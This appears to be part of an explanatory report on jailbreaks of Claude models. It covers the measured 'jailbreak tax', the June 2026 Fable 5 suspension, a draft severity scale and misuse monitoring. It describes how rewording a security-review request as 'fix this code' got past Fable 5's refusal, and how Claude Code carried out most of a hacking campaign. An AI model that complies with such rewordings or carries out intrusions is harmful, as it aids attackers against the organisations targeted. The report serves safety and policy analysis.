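Much of the difference arose because Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Most jailbreaks without ciphers reduced accuracy by less than 10% for every model except Haiku. GCG suffixes barely reduced even Haiku's accuracy, presumably because they leave the question readable. Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the prompt generally reduced accuracy more (rank correlation 0.69).

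The tax was higher on questions that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and 12.0% on a biology test that mostly required recall. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak uses capacity the model needs for the question, and that small errors then build up from step to step. They did not test this explanation, and five benchmarks are too few to establish the pattern.

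A simple calculation shows how much such errors could matter. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the task with a probability of

$$0.95^{10}\approx 0.60$$

If a jailbreak lowers the model's accuracy on each step to 88%, a tax of about 7%, the probability of completing all ten steps falls to $0.88^{10}$, or about 28%. The tax on the whole task is then more than 50%. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues tested some of the jailbreaks on a version of Opus 4.6 trained without the usual refusals. They found an average tax of 40% on a task where the model had to act as an agent.

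### Can a developer rely on the tax?

A safety case is a developer's structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. In it, the developer might argue that a jailbreak would reduce a powerful model to the level of a weaker one already on the market. Zhu and colleagues' results count against this argument. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort still did better on every benchmark with jailbreaks than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without them. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not assume any loss of ability unless they have measured it for the particular model, jailbreak and task.

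The average jailbreak tax also matters less than it seems, because an attacker can choose whichever successful jailbreak lowers the model's performance least. One automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's scores by only 2%.

However, all 28 jailbreaks in the study were fixed templates, some combined with a cipher, and none needed a language model to write it. Zhu and colleagues did not retest the rewriting methods that had the highest tax in 2025, so their results don't show whether the tax on rewriting has fallen too. This gap matters because two rewriting methods, persuasion and tree search, worked best in Franco's tests of the strongest Claude models.

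The study also measured the tax separately from whether a jailbreak works, and most of the 28 jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers. Multiple-choice tests may also hide some of the damage, since a model that guesses among four options still scores about 25%, but guessing wouldn't produce the complete set of instructions an attacker needs.

### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, a dispute over one jailbreak took two of the most capable AI models out of use for more than two weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a small group of trusted organisations could use Mythos 5, for defensive work.

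On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied worldwide, including to foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees there. According to a Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. He cited laws that let the government control civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

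The government was worried that a jailbreak had made Fable 5 as dangerous as Mythos 5. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, which relied largely on unnamed officials, reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. One official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding. People close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to fix anything, and said that in the first call it was given no details and was only asked to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

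Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the order. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The technique, as the company understood it, amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

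The most detailed outside account came from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who set up the Pentagon's first programme of rewards for reporting software flaws. Anthropic had sent her the research paper privately. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code" instead. The researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, through a manual process with several steps.

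The small rewording changed the purpose of the request from finding weaknesses to fixing them. The two tasks overlap, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and the repair shows where the flaw was. Moussouris argued that this was not a jailbreak, since defenders need this help every day, and that trying to block it would make the model worse at defence. Other security experts told CyberScoop that the research had not shown anyone gaining dangerous new abilities.

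When Anthropic restored the models, it said that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Its first statement had not mentioned this code. But Anthropic also tested older and weaker models on the same material, and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open Chinese model, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

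If those tests are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Moussouris's account supports its description of the technique. The government's case is harder to assess because officials gave few specifics. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick for the technical evidence and asked whether other models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). At a hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also said other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

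### How the controls ended

The Commerce Department relaxed the controls in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, citing "significant progress" in daily talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June, he lifted the restrictions on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The German broadcaster DW reported that Lutnick kept the right to bring the restrictions back.

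Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. However, it wrongly flags ordinary requests to write and debug code more often, much as Moussouris had warned. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Opus 4.8 was one of the models that had found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests, so the fix probably did little to stop an attacker who wanted those particular flaws. It may still help if similar wording could get more dangerous work out of Fable 5.

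### A scale for severity

The dispute was hard to settle partly because companies and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. After restoring the models, Anthropic published a draft scale that scores cybersecurity jailbreaks on four criteria. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
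| Capability gain | Common tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts' work |
| Breadth | It works on one narrow target | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works with a single prompt, or within a try or two |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

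The four scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational only) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Assessors can raise the calculated level, for instance if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it.

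Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to discover it at that time would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

A copied single prompt tends to score high for ease of weaponisation and discoverability, since anyone can paste it into a chat window. Its severity depends mainly on what the model can do and how many tasks the prompt unlocks. The Fable 5 dispute was about these two questions. By Anthropic's account, the capability gain was about zero and the jailbreak would be CJS-0. If the workaround gave access to all of Mythos 5's abilities, as Fox Business reported, it would score near the top for both capability gain and breadth.

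The scale measures the gain from a jailbreak against the help other available models already give. If several companies release equally capable models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them scores low, so each company could call its own jailbreaks minor while the total danger grew. The scale is better for deciding how urgently to fix a particular jailbreak than for judging whether the industry's safeguards are good enough.

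Adding up the scores is also rough, because a jailbreak with a small capability gain can reach a higher level by being public and easy to use. That may be reasonable, since more people can use it, but the draft does not derive the weights from data on actual harm. Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and has asked for criticism. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed its own rating system, which also considers capability gain, scope and ease of use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws.

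### Misuse outside the laboratory

Attackers have already used AI models to do real damage, but the best-known case involved much more than one forbidden answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) summarises a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025. Suspected state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and the model carried out most of the operation itself. By September 2026, Anthropic had found criminal groups and politically motivated hackers running similar campaigns, according to its threat report.

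These cases show that misuse of AI models is a real danger, but not how often it relied on a single prompt. An intrusion takes a long series of actions, such as finding a way in, getting passwords and copying data. One message might persuade an agent to begin, but it also has to keep going, and at each further step the model could refuse or a filter could block it. The success rate for single replies is therefore a poor guide to how often a whole intrusion would succeed.

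Published cases also leave out misuse that the companies failed to notice. Zhang and colleagues describe a method in which Claude assesses each conversation after replying, recording whether the request was harmful and whether it refused. Since June 2026, this has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. At a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of conversations, it caught 78% of those that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful and 94% of the most serious. These figures compare one automated judge with another, so they would not include misuse that both missed.

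Zhang and colleagues argue that monitoring for misuse has to improve as quickly as the models do, because advances in coding, reasoning and autonomy make new models more useful to attackers. Better filters matter more as models become more capable, even if the share of attacks that succeed stays the same. A more capable model can give an attacker help that no other tool offers, and if the trend Zhu and colleagues found continues, a jailbreak will reduce its abilities less than it would a weaker model's.
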